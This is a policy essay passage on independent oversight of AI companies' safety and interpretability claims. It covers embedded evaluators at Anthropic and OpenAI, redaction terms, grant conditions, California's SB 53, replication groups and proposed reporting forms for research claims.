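A company that can't publish its evidence can let an outsider inspect it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team of six from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

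In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The chair of a UK parliamentary committee then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not supply the missing material and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

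METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In an earlier exercise with four companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR could tell readers that no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. An interpretability form could similarly include a question about whether a confidential result would change how readers interpret the public ones.

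An outside assessor can also question a company's own document. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, then updated its review in anticipation of changes to the public version. It promised another update if the final changes affected its opinion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that the evaluators had seen five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. This resembles the expert check at *BMJ Open*, except that the journal's editor could reject the manuscript, while METR can only publish its disagreement.

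OpenAI's arrangements give assessors less freedom. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce also can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

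Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes a term that prevents OpenAI from demanding a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, which would suit an interpretability check. Another, more restrictive term prevents Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

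Goodfire is the assessor that focuses on interpretability. Its researchers will examine models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but helping a company's engineers is different from checking what the company tells the public.

Critics doubt that these arrangements amount to real oversight. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, because METR is too small, has close social ties to AI companies and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges is right about the lack of authority,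 since none of the published terms lets an assessor block a system card and no assessor appears to have done so.

But access is valuable even without a veto. An assessor inside the company could run the missing random-direction control, which no conference reviewer could do on a private model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes assessments in which evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims, then report the results publicly. A claim such as "suppressing this direction makes the model misbehave more" would fit that design well. The current pilots mostly address other questions, so an assessor would have to ask for interpretability claims to be included.

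### Conditions attached to money

Paying for these checks is also difficult, because evaluators who depend on a company for money have a reason to avoid offending it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond the cost of computing, equipment and workspace, so it needs other funding.

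Government agencies and charities could pay for checks on interpretability research themselves. They could also attach a reporting form to their grants in the field and hold back the last payment until researchers submit it, as one British health funder does with final reports. The official in charge of the grant could then reject an incomplete form. No funder is widely known to have withheld money from an interpretability project over a missing control.

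A grant condition would reach many academics and small nonprofits, including those who publish on forums instead of at conferences. Applicants could also name their null control before running any experiments. The condition's main weakness is that it wouldn't reach the interpretability teams at the largest companies, which don't depend on grants and whose work is hardest for outsiders to check.

### Disclosure duties in law

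A law could require AI companies to follow reporting rules. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to say how much outside evaluators were involved. Companies may redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version. The state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations, including materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

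The law doesn't set standards for interpretability evidence, so a company could comply without mentioning any controls. The attorney general can sue a company after it publishes a report but doesn't approve the report beforehand, and it would be hard to prove that a weak experiment made a statement misleading. A legislature could more easily require companies to report facts that a non-expert can verify, such as whether anyone outside the team reran the experiment. A statute shouldn't specify particular controls, because they go out of date too quickly.

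### Groups that repeat other people's experiments

Replication groups can test a published claim without anyone's permission if they can get the model and the code. Second Look Research specialises in this work. According to Roe, fellows in its programme at the University of Chicago's XLab replicate "load-bearing" AI safety papers, meaning those that other work depends on. One replication reproduced all three main claims of an interpretability paper on how adversarial attacks exploit features that share neurons.

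The group found that some codebases were incomplete or unavailable, and that others used settings that differed from the paper. A reporting form could have exposed the missing code, and it might have exposed the different settings if authors had compared their code with the paper when filling it in. Once the group has a working version, it expects to rerun most experiments on a new model for no more than $5,000 each. At that price, 20 experiments would cost at most $100,000, a small sum for a large funder.

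Career incentives may be a bigger obstacle than money. A rerun that finds nothing new seldom leads to a publication, so experienced researchers prefer other work, and Second Look plans to give much of the rerunning to a part-time undergraduate. Second Look can't refuse a bad report or make authors correct one. It also can't test claims about the internals of private models unless a company gives it the kind of access that METR has.

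### A short form for notes and a full form for safety claims

A single form for everything would be too long for a remark in a lab meeting and not thorough enough for a decision to release a model. An informal note could have four lines: which model and data the researchers used, how many prompts or examples they tried, which obvious control they didn't run, and where the code is or why they haven't released it. Writing it would take a few minutes, and nobody would have to approve the answers.

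A company should complete the full form whenever it uses a finding as evidence in a safety decision, wherever the finding first appeared. The form would include the items in the checklist for the John-and-Mary circuit. The company would also state what decision the claim supports, what would change if the claim were wrong, what information the company has withheld, and who outside the team reran the main experiment.

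A company might still base a carefully documented claim on a method that it has described only in an informal note. Lan and colleagues propose auditing systems that trace the assumptions, experiments and other claims that a conclusion depends on. If a rule required this tracing, the company would also have to complete a full form for the earlier note before relying on it.

The work would be manageable. Checking ten such claims in a system card would take about 34 hours at the pace of the human judges in *The Story is Not the Science*. Experiments on the largest models would take longer, but a company that spends months testing a model could probably spare another week or two.

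If the form were too burdensome, a company could avoid it by leaving interpretability out of its system cards, and the public would learn less. The company should therefore be free to publish a finding even if it enters "not done" or "withheld" on the form. The only consequence would be that whoever approves the release would not count that finding as evidence that the model is safe. If the company counted it anyway, an embedded assessor could report this publicly.
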